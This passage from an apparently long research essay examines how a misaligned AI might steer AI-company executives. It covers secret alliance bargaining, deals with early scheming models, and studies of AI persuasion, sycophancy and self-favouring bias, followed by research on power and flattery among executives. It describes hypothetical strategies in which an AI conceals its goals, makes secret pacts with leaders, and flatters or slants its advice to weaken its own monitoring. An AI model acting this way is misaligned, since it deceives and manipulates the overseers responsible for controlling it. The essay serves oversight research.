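An executive can also accept because they overestimate q. Suppose a secure executive puts q at 0.5 when it is really 0.1. The alliance seems to be worth 50, more than the 40 from refusing, but it is actually worth 10, so the executive unknowingly gives up 30. Even the aggrieved executive would do slightly better by refusing, with 15 instead of 10. Overconfidence is common among executives, and an AI that wanted an alliance would have reason to encourage it.

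### Why the AI would stop paying

Backward induction, which means working out a game from its last move, gives one reason to think a promise is unlikely to be kept. Suppose an executive can do an AI four favours, one each quarter, and each is worth 5 to the AI. Doing a favour leaves the executive worse off, so the executive helps only in return for a reward. Delivering that reward afterwards lowers the AI's payoff by 1.

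Once the AI has received the last favour it needs, in the fourth quarter, paying for it would cost 1 and gain nothing, so the AI wouldn't pay. The executive foresees this and refuses the fourth favour. In the third quarter, the AI would have paid to secure the fourth favour, but that favour isn't coming whether it pays or not. The AI therefore has no reason to pay, and the executive refuses the third favour as well. The same reasoning eliminates the second favour and then the first, so the alliance never begins.

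Cooperation can survive if neither side knows when the relationship will end. If there is always more than a one-in-five chance that the executive will be useful again next quarter, the AI gains by giving up 1 now to maintain the relationship. But this works only if the executive's usefulness doesn't fade predictably. If both sides can see that the chance will fall below one in five by the end of next year and stay there, they can expect cooperation to fail then, which removes the reason to cooperate in the quarter before, and so on back to the present.

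*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that people rarely know when they will deal with each other for the last time, but that sometimes one side becomes so strong that the repeated game is obviously over. Its example is Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces. The East India Company offered to help him become ruler, but before long the Company was ruling Bengal itself. The supplement also acknowledges that many rulers have rewarded their backers generously, even foreign ones.

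Backward induction assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and care only about their payoffs. People in laboratory games often cooperate until close to the last round, and an AI that has learned from human examples might keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that weaker AIs might do this, but predicts that they would lose the habit as they became superintelligent, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. That prediction is contestable, but the book's point about verification is harder to answer. Even if some AIs could commit to keeping their word, an executive couldn't tell them from AIs that were lying or mistaken about their own future behaviour, and the AI might have designed any test the executive used.

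AIs might solve this problem among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares' institute studied simple programs that could read each other's code, and built one that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will too. Two such programs cooperate with each other. Humans can't read an AI's reasoning in nearly this much detail, so two misaligned AIs might form a stable alliance that neither could form with an executive. The American and Chinese AIs in AI 2027 do roughly this.

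### The AI's reasons for distrust

At the start of an alliance, the risk falls on the AI, which has to reveal that it has goals of its own. The executive could respond by exposing, retraining or replacing it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), notes that negotiating is riskier for an AI than for humans, because the humans keep what they learn, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum copy adds that an AI might avoid even thinking through an offer if someone could read its reasoning.

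The AI also has to work out whether the offer is real. Developers routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers control much of what an AI sees and believes. A message in which a chief executive proposes a secret pact would look much like a test of whether the model would accept, so a cautious AI would decline or report the message.

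Even a sincere executive might be unable to keep a promise to the AI, because the board could dismiss the executive or the company could retire the model for ordinary commercial reasons. An executive at risk of dismissal is easier to tempt but has less to offer the AI.

Once the executive has done the first serious favour, however, the executive can't expose the AI without admitting to having helped it, and the AI can't expose the executive without revealing itself. This could hold an alliance together for a while without any trust. The threat of exposure stops deterring the AI when it no longer fears retraining, which is roughly when it no longer needs the executive. It may stop deterring the executive earlier, if they are about to be caught and can hope for leniency by confessing first.

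### Proposals for credible deals with AIs

Some safety researchers want companies to make open deals with misaligned AIs, and they face the same commitment problems. Redwood Research concentrates on "early" models, which have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future themselves and can expect more capable models to replace them. In the proposed deal, such a model might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that pursued the model's harmless aims. Redwood expects a powerful AI with large ambitions to ignore the offer and try to take over.

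The foundation is meant to solve the problem of trusting the company. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the AI's interests, so the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the company. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side. The company could build a reputation by paying immediately for help it can check at once. It could also spend money and political capital on legal arrangements that would be pointless if it meant to cheat. Delayed payment also addresses the AI's commitment problem, because it gives the AI a stake in a future where humans are in control.

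*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. Courts would then enforce agreements between humans and AIs, and many small trades could make peace more valuable to both sides than conflict. AIs have no such rights yet, and the effect of these rights would depend on an AI remaining too weak to ignore a court's judgment.

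The AI safety researcher Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies publish honesty policies that state when they intend to tell AIs the truth. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, he suggests that moral feeling could make these policies more credible, because people who think it wrong to betray an AI have an extra reason to keep their promises. His *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* also covers how to structure payments.

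### Could a secret alliance use the same devices?

Most of these devices depend on other people knowing about the deal. A secret ally can't go to court or appeal to trustees. The AI also can't rely on a later investigation to secure its reward, as it would in an open deal, because a secret alliance depends on nobody ever examining the records. A company's reputation for keeping its public promises is weak evidence of what its chief executive will do in private.

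The exception is a deal that both sides fulfill quickly. An AI that helps an executive win an argument this week in return for an exemption next week doesn't need a foundation, and neither side loses much if the other cheats. An alliance made up of such small exchanges, with neither side owing the other much at any time, fits the theory best. It would lead to the same gradual loss of control as a series of small territorial concessions.

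Methods for communicating honestly with an AI could also be misused. Redwood Research suggests a norm that companies never lie to an AI when its prompt contains special markers that only the company can produce. This would help an AI recognise a genuine offer, but an executive who could add the markers without anyone else's approval could make a secret offer just as convincing. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a small set of people, such as developers or safety researchers, could start without wider political support. That makes the deals more practical, but it also gives those people an opportunity to bargain for themselves. A company could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve each use of the markers and by sending a record of each use to its board.

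Open deals might also make secret ones less attractive. Redwood lists influencing employees among the things an early misaligned AI might try because its other options are poor. A credible public offer from the company would give the AI a better option, and a disloyal executive would have to offer more than the company did.

### Would a rational executive simply refuse?

An executive with good prospects and an accurate view of the AI would probably turn down an alliance, because bargaining theory suggests that the AI is likely to break its promise eventually. A knowing, long-term pact is therefore one of the less likely forms of steering.

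The executives who accept a misaligned AI's offer will be the ones who most overestimate its reliability or have the least to lose, and an AI that reads their correspondence might be able to identify them. If a company has eight senior leaders, and each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging such an offer badly enough to accept it, the chance that at least one would accept is about 34%. The AI can't safely ask all eight, because a single refusal could expose it, so it would have to pick someone likely to accept or avoid making an explicit offer.

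An unspoken arrangement would be safer for both. The executive asks for help against a rival, the AI provides it, and the executive lifts a restriction that had slowed the work. Neither mentions a bargain, and the executive may never think of it as one. In the comments on Forethought's paper about coups, one participant uses "divide and rule" for the broader strategy, in which a misaligned AI gains influence by offering greedy people chances to increase their own power. Another describes AIs that keep a human leader in place after a coup because doing so is convenient for international politics, while the leader believes he is in charge.

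The commitment problem offers no protection in that last case. A leader who thinks the AI is an obedient tool has no reason to ask whether the chance that it will keep a promise is above 0.4, and the AI doesn't have to make a credible promise to someone who doesn't know a bargain is needed.

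## Experiments: AI persuasion and sycophancy

If a leader never realises that an AI has its own aims, the AI doesn't need to offer a bargain and can rely on argument and flattery. Researchers have measured the effects of both on thousands of people, mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. Applying the results to a chief executive therefore requires adjustments, some of which make the danger look larger and some smaller.

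### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the large study that Clark reported in his newsletter, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

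| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | Further shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for that charity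 for seven years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing a partner's false claims.

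A chief executive who receives a long, fluent memo on test results has a similar problem, since there is rarely time to check 37 claims. Limiting the length of AI advice might therefore be a simple protection. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater, though, and because the researchers changed length and speed together, nobody knows whether limiting length alone would have the same effect.

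When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is somewhat reassuring about a leader's general outlook, but less so about a release decision, which a leader might make the same afternoon, before the effect has faded.

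The participants also didn't know their persuaders, and they were discussing policies they had no power over. An executive, by contrast, can consult experts and has a career at stake. The researchers had told every model to persuade, using a strategy already known to work, so the experiments measure what the models can do when asked and provide no evidence that a model would try this on its own.

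### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI might avoid attention by slipping its arguments into ordinary work a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

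The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert campaign, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

These figures give some idea of how much persuasion might change a company decision. If 40% of people support a measure, a rise of 21 points multiplies the odds of support by about 2.3, and a rise of 1 point by about 1.04. Those factors would raise a committee's chance of approving an early release from 20% to about 37% and 21%, respectively. A factor of ten, which a commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario guessed as an upper limit, would raise it to 71%. The two smaller factors are based on measurements, but of voters' opinions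 on basic income, which are a poor substitute for a committee's vote.

The covert campaign was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for participants the argument never reached only doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068.

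The effect also didn't seem to build up over time. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no further. This counts against the idea that a long series of nudges will gradually change someone's mind. It isn't strong evidence about executives, though, because even the most exposed third of participants averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and a chief executive who uses an AI adviser for safety decisions could have that many in one morning.

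Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert one. Among people whose chats had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who received the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

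A smaller test from the same project is closer to a leader's situation. During the first month, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Participants knew the subject, but presumably not that the researchers had told some chatbots to take a side. A chief executive who asks an AI for a memo on monitoring is in much the same position. The AI can discuss the subject directly instead of working it into a conversation about something else, and it may have several pages to do so.

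A misaligned AI may not have to hide that it is arguing. A leader who asks for a recommendation expects a case for it, so the AI only has to conceal why it prefers that recommendation. The open conversation may therefore be a better guide to the danger than the covert campaign. But the experiment did not test open advocacy by a trusted adviser, because the open persuader was a chatbot inside a survey and not the assistant participants had used for three months. Trust might add to the effect. Participants who trusted the platform beforehand moved further under the covert campaign than those who did not (0.060 against 0.021), but that difference could easily be chance.

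So a misaligned AI would probably gain little by slipping its views into unrelated work, and more by waiting until a leader asked for them. Participants in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors can look for hidden persuasion because it must still appear in what a chatbot writes. At an AI company, that requires someone other than the chief executive to have access to the chief executive's chatbot conversations.

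### Flattery and trust

Sycophancy could make a leader easier to steer before the AI argues for anything. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with advice from people. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that all of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

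They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those whose behaviour it endorsed rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined a conflict.

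Participants rated the flattering chatbot's answers as higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as objective or fair. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but flattery influenced them just as much. A leader who is sceptical of AI in general might therefore be less protected against flattery than they suppose.

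Suppose a chief executive overrules the head of safety and asks an AI adviser whether that was reasonable. In the experiments, flattering replies were less likely to address the other person's point of view, so the chief executive would probably hear less of the head of safety's case. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took a neutral reply as approval. The chief executive would come away more certain, less inclined to repair the relationship, and more willing to bring the next question to the AI.

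A misaligned AI could exploit all of this by agreeing with the leader for months about matters that don't affect it, then using the trust it had earned to influence one decision about its own monitoring. This last step is untested, because the researchers measured trust just after a single exchange and did not check whether people gave more weight to later advice on another subject. The results may also not carry over from quarrels with friends to business decisions, where a leader may have more practice at hearing or ignoring criticism.

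A model can flatter people without planning to influence them. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and if users rate flattering answers higher, training will favour flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after it became excessively flattering. Chief executives also get plenty of flattery from humans. Flattery from an AI may harm a leader's judgement equally whether or not the AI has an aim. But a purely sycophantic model would agree just as readily with a chief executive who wanted twice as much monitoring, so it could make a cautious company more cautious.

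### Managers, ChatGPT and a share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives saw recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and forecast the price one month ahead. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

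The finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single outcome. Everyone forecast the same share over the same month, and a sudden jump in Nvidia's price would have made the optimists look right. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen sharply, and that may have led both people and ChatGPT to predict further gains.

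ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade these managers and nothing to gain from Nvidia's share price, but they still left the conversation more confident. A more confident leader has less reason to consult colleagues, and in this experiment colleagues helped. To steer a leader who already leans toward a risky decision, an AI might need to do little more than increase that leader's confidence.

Executives who forecast a share price a month ahead can find out within that month whether they were wrong. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes routine decisions from strategic ones, which usually belong to top management, have long horizons and involve much more uncertainty. Weakening a model's monitoring is a strategic decision, and an overconfident leader might not find out for years that it was a mistake.

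### Do models tilt their advice?

In the experiments described so far, the models were either told to persuade or had no obvious stake in the result. Other researchers have studied whether models tilt their advice toward their own views, or toward outcomes that favour AI, without being told to.

*Cui bono? ChatGPT-4o shows non-deceptive strategic persuasion*, a 40-hour course project, directly tested on a very small scale whether GPT-4o, a 2024 model, would steer decisions about AI safety research. The author gave the model 20 decisions, on subjects such as withholding capability scores and restricting access, and counted how often it pushed the user toward the choice that favoured AI over safety. It did this at least once under every version of the prompt. The author expected a deceptive model to do it more in real use than in tests, but GPT-4o did it less.

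We can conclude very little from this, because the author ran each version only once, with a single exchange per decision, and GPT-4o played the user and the judge as well as the adviser. The prompt also told the model to pick a side and explain why, so an ordinary opinion could count as an attempt at persuasion. The project adapted a benchmark from the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. In one of FAR.AI's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with a request to persuade someone to join ISIS. This is closer to a leader misusing an AI than to an AI steering a leader, because the model was obeying a harmful order.

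Better evidence shows that models favor AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in most of the models' lists of recommendations, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title to an AI-related one, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. This bias could come from enthusiasm for AI in the models' training text. Even so, an executive who consulted these models about how fast to build AI would be getting advice that overrates AI.

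Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found a way to separate sycophancy from a model's own pull. They put 220 questions with no agreed answer to six models, including 20 questions about how far to rely on AI. First they made the model choose a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked for help as a user leaning toward that side and as a user leaning against it. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the side the adviser had chosen. If the two scores are a and b, then

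model's pull = (a + b) / 2

user's pull = (a − b) / 2.

A perfectly sycophantic model scores +4 with the user who agrees with it and −4 with the user who disagrees, so its own pull is 0 and the user's is 4. A model that gives both users its own opinion at full strength scores +4 with both, so its own pull is 4 and the user's is 0.

On public policy, the French model Ministral mostly sided with the user, whose view had a pull of 3.04, against 0.30 for the model's own. Grok 4.6's own view had the strongest pull of any model's, at 1.52, against 1.41 for the user's. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly declined to reach a verdict. All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so these differences come from training, not ability. The models pushed their own side hardest on moral dilemmas and least on policy. Whether a release is safe enough is partly a moral question, so results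 from political questions may understate how hard models would push their own side on it.

When a user leaned against the model's view, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not mention having a view of its own. A chief executive could easily mistake such a reply for a neutral review of the evidence. The models' views are probably by-products of training rather than part of a hidden plan. The researchers tested only single messages, with one wording for each type of request.

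Pradhan and colleagues had access to the internal activity of three of the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell which side each model was on. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies showed almost no trace of its own side. Pushing the internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. A frontier developer has full access to its own models and could try this on the AI that advises its executives. The method's main weakness is that the researchers learned each model's side by asking it. A misaligned AI that was hiding its aims would presumably lie at that stage too, so the probe would be trained on false answers.

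In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) changed a detail that should make no difference and compared the answers, a method that doesn't rely on a model's self-reports. Claude Opus 4.8 put the chance of the AI bubble bursting lower for a user thinking of investing in Anthropic, its own developer, than for one considering OpenAI. In another test, a user with a job offer asked Claude Fable 5 for research on how much interesting work matters. Some answers cited a paper suggesting that people can make a dull job interesting. This paper appeared in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

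Another of their tests shows how such a slant can develop. The researchers asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, adding that money would go to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one run with Claude Opus 4.6, the donation depended on an answer of 40 million or less. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while stating that it was ignoring the threshold. To a chief executive, that reasoning would have looked like a careful reconsideration of the evidence.

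The biases toward a model's own company were small. They appeared mostly in Claude models, while GPT models showed a bias only when grading answers and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results don't rank the companies fairly. Grading may matter most at an AI developer, because companies use models to monitor and evaluate other models. When Betley and colleagues had Claude choose the best of four answers to mathematical problems, it chose the answer labelled as coming from an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled as coming from GPT-4o 26% of the time, although the same model had written all four. In a similar test on everyday questions, telling the graders not to load the labels removed the bias.

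A company could use the same method on its AI adviser. It might ask many times whether a system needs less monitoring, describing the system half the time as the adviser's own successor and half the time as a competitor's model. A consistent difference would suggest that the adviser was favouring its successor. But the bias shows up only across many answers, and an executive usually asks once. A capable model might also recognise the comparison and answer both versions alike. When answering the question about the AI bubble, Claude often said it had a conflict of interest, but its estimates still favoured Anthropic.

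## Studies of executives: power, overconfidence and flattery

A slanted recommendation changes a company decision only if the leader gives it weight, and leaders differ in how much they heed advice. Psychologists and management researchers studied these differences long before executives could consult an AI. Their work suggests that feeling powerful makes people ignore good advice and that high status attracts flattery, so the same leader could easily have both problems.

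### How power affects advice-taking

Experiments on advice usually follow the same steps. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how far the participant moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

Most people give advice too little weight, even when they hold no power. Someone who guesses 100, hears an adviser guess 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is about typical. If the two people know equally much, averaging their guesses (a weight of 0.5) would be more accurate because their errors partly cancel out.

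In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), See, Morrison and colleagues tested whether power makes people give less weight to advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, others about a time when they lacked it, and a third group about their recent meals. All saw advice that was correct to the nearest dollar. Those who had recalled having power gave it a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking power and 0.26 for the meals group. In a similar experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees, and the weights were 0.19 with power and 0.25 without.

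Participants who felt powerful made first estimates that were no more accurate than anyone else's, but they were more confident in them, which partly explained why they listened less. In the tuition experiment, their final answers were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086), so the evidence that power reduces listening is stronger than the evidence that it makes the final judgement worse.

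In a workplace study, the same researchers asked 208 incoming business students, most of them still in jobs, to rate their own power. They also asked roughly four coworkers of each student how open the student was to advice. Students who reported more power got slightly lower ratings, but only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the student and whether they thought the student a good leader. The unadjusted correlation was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The students were 28 years old on average, and few can have had anything like a chief executive's authority.

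Suppose a chief executive plans two more weeks of testing before a release, and the head of safety recommends ten. Averaging the two would give six weeks. A chief executive who gave the advice a weight of 0.28 would settle on a little over four weeks, and one who gave it 0.19 would settle on about three and a half. In this example, the ordinary habit of discounting advice shortens testing by about twelve days compared with averaging, and power shortens it by only about five more.

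### Do powerful people ignore experts too?

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported much larger effects using a similar writing exercise. They also varied how expert the adviser was said to be. In one experiment, with 132 students, some advisers had supposedly practised the task ten times with feedback. In another, with 199 students, the adviser had supposedly finished either in the top 5% of an earlier session or in the middle. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice completely.

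| Adviser | Participants who felt powerful | Participants who felt powerless |
|---|---:|---:|
| No practice | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Ten practice rounds | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Participants who felt powerless listened more to advisers who knew more, while those who felt powerful ignored experts about as often as they ignored novices. Tost and colleagues think an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, so the powerful person starts competing over who is right. Their last experiment supports this. They had 202 adults recall having power, then told some they would later cooperate with the adviser and others they would compete. Those expecting to compete ignored top experts in 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for those expecting to cooperate.

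These results need more caution than usual because Harvard later dismissed the paper's second author, Francesca Gino, in a misconduct case, as GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) first reported. The Harvard Crimson reported that an 18-month investigation by Harvard Business School had concluded that she committed academic misconduct. The accusations concern fabricated data in at least four papers, according to Poets&Quants' *After losing tenure, Francesca Gino maintains her innocence* (2025). The 2012 paper doesn't appear to be one of them. The Many Co-Authors project has asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data for each of their joint studies came from, but it publishes their answers without vetting them.

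Estimates of the effect's size differ widely, which is another reason for caution. In studies using jars of coins, Tost and colleagues found that feeling powerful lowered the average weight on advice from 0.63 to 0.14, while See and colleagues found a fall from 0.28 to 0.19. Differences between the participants, and the cash that Tost and colleagues offered for accurate answers, might explain some of the gap. The smaller estimate is safer to rely on. But See and colleagues did not vary the adviser's expertise, so their experiments can't confirm that powerful people ignore experts as readily as novices.

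### Why a dismissive leader may still be easy to steer

A leader who ignores human advisers may ignore an AI as well, so an arrogant leader may be harder to steer through advice than a humble one. If the AI in the testing example recommended no further testing, a chief executive who gave its advice a weight of 0.19 would cut the planned two weeks by less than three days.

This protection disappears when the AI agrees with the leader that two weeks is plenty, because the leader then has no disagreement to discount. The head of safety still wants ten weeks, but the leader is now more confident and has even less reason to listen to her. If the AI's support lowered the weight on her advice from 0.19 to 0.1, the company would test for under three weeks instead of three and a half. The 0.1 is a guess, but See and colleagues found that more confident people gave advice less weight.

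This kind of agreement helps a misaligned AI only with plans the leader already favours, but a chief executive in a hurry may favour faster releases and fewer restrictions on internal agents.

The research on competition suggests that leaders may also respond differently to an AI than to a human expert. A head of safety who turns out to be right gains standing, perhaps at the chief executive's expense. An AI assistant isn't competing for anyone's job, and a leader probably thinks of it as a helper. If Tost and colleagues are right about rivalry, a powerful leader might accept criticism from an AI that would irritate them if it came from a colleague. However, people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. The comparison is also speculative because the advisers in the power experiments were all supposedly human and gave only a single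 number, without an argument.

Power may also reduce the amount of human advice a leader hears. Tost, Gino and Larrick, in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, found that formal leaders who felt powerful dominated discussions, and that their teams communicated less and performed worse. The same caution about Gino's work applies. If the finding holds, a leader could come to depend on an AI without deciding to, because staff stop volunteering their opinions while the AI continues to answer every question.

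Ignoring advice is sometimes reasonable. In three studies, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich found that "agentic" people, roughly those who are assertive and self-reliant, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. Their first estimates were more accurate than other people's, which partly justified their confidence. A founder who has repeatedly been right about what AI could do, when most experts disagreed, also has some reason to trust their own judgement, though being good at predicting a model's capabilities doesn't necessarily make someone good at judging whether it is safe.

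### Flattery of chief executives

The best evidence on flattery comes from chief executives rather than students. In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) collected survey answers from 451 chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million, and from 3,135 of their directors and fellow executives. They compared the answers with changes in each company's strategy over the next two years.

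On average, each colleague admitted to exaggerating the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue 3.64 times in the past year, and to expressing agreement with the chief executive's views without fully sharing them 3.31 times. The survey also counted true but incomplete statements, such as praising one part of a strategy and leaving out the part the speaker disliked. In an interview, one manager recalled complimenting a chief executive on leading a company through a bad period, without mentioning that the whole industry had been recovering at the time.

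Park et al. found that chief executives with prestigious board seats, degrees and club memberships received more flattery, especially from people of lower status. Those who were flattered more were also more overconfident, measured by how much higher they rated their own judgement than their colleagues did. When their companies did badly, the overconfident leaders changed strategy less, which the researchers estimate contributed to further poor results.

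The relationships were fairly weak. The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so differences in flattery could account for only about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. The measure of overconfidence also assumes that the colleagues' ratings were right, so a chief executive with better judgement than colleagues recognised would count as overconfident.

Since nobody assigned flatterers to chief executives at random, something else might explain the pattern. Vain leaders could attract flatterers, or weak leaders could need more encouragement. Park and coauthors addressed some of these possibilities. The leaders' colleagues did not have a lower opinion of the leaders they flattered most. The results also held when the researchers controlled for how overconfident the leaders had been a year earlier, which they could do for 313 of them.

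One finding is that flattered chief executives heard about as much bad news as others, including news of poor results, new competitors and unhappy investors. Park and colleagues argue that overconfident leaders are more likely to blame such problems on the economy or on their subordinates. If that is right, accurate reports alone can't protect a chief executive from the effects of flattery. An AI adviser could report every failed safety test and still do harm by repeatedly telling the chief executive that few leaders would have handled the situation so well.

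Leaders often fail to discount flattery even though they know it exists. According to research that Park and colleagues review, people easily recognise flattery of others but are less suspicious of compliments to themselves. They search their memories for past successes that make the compliment seem true, and they question it less if they have heard it before. Experienced managers disguise flattery, for example by asking the chief executive for advice. An AI could do the same by asking how the leader had seen a market change coming.

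An AI adviser could flatter a chief executive in several conversations a day, far more often than the seven exaggerations a year by human flatterers in this study. But the source of the praise may matter too. People examine praise less critically when it comes from a recognised expert, and the flatterers in this study were mostly directors and executives from outside the leader's own management team. A chief executive may not care whether an AI admires the company's strategy, at least until the AI has been right about strategy a few times.

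Human flatterers may eventually reveal what they really think. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: Executives who flatter CEOs most also develop greatest resentment for them*, described a survey of 3,895 pairs of chief executives and top managers. Managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive could come to resent them, and some later criticised them to journalists. A misaligned AI has no obvious reason to reveal its views while it still needs the leader's trust.

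Flattery makes a leader less likely to abandon the existing strategy, so a misaligned AI would gain most from flattering leaders whose strategy already suited it. Park and colleagues measured strategy mainly through spending, debt and the range of businesses a company was in, so we don't know whether flattery would have the same effect on monitoring or release decisions. The effect might be stronger there, because leaders can explain away an ambiguous test result more easily than poor profits.

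Companies sometimes correct the problem by replacing the leader. One of the researchers told Henretty (2012, *Mirror, mirror*), in an interview for Northwestern University, that chief executives who received a lot of flattery while their companies underperformed were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. A 64% increase would take a 10% chance of dismissal to about 16%. But dismissal comes only after the poor results, and a leader who expects it has less to lose by accepting an AI's offer of help.

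More encouragingly, the survey also found that chief executives changed strategy more if they asked for strategic advice from people who weren't their friends or whose careers had been in other fields. The advice may not have caused the changes, since open-minded leaders might simply do both. Still, asking an outsider takes little effort and gives the leader an opinion from outside the usual group of admirers.

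### Narcissism and overconfidence

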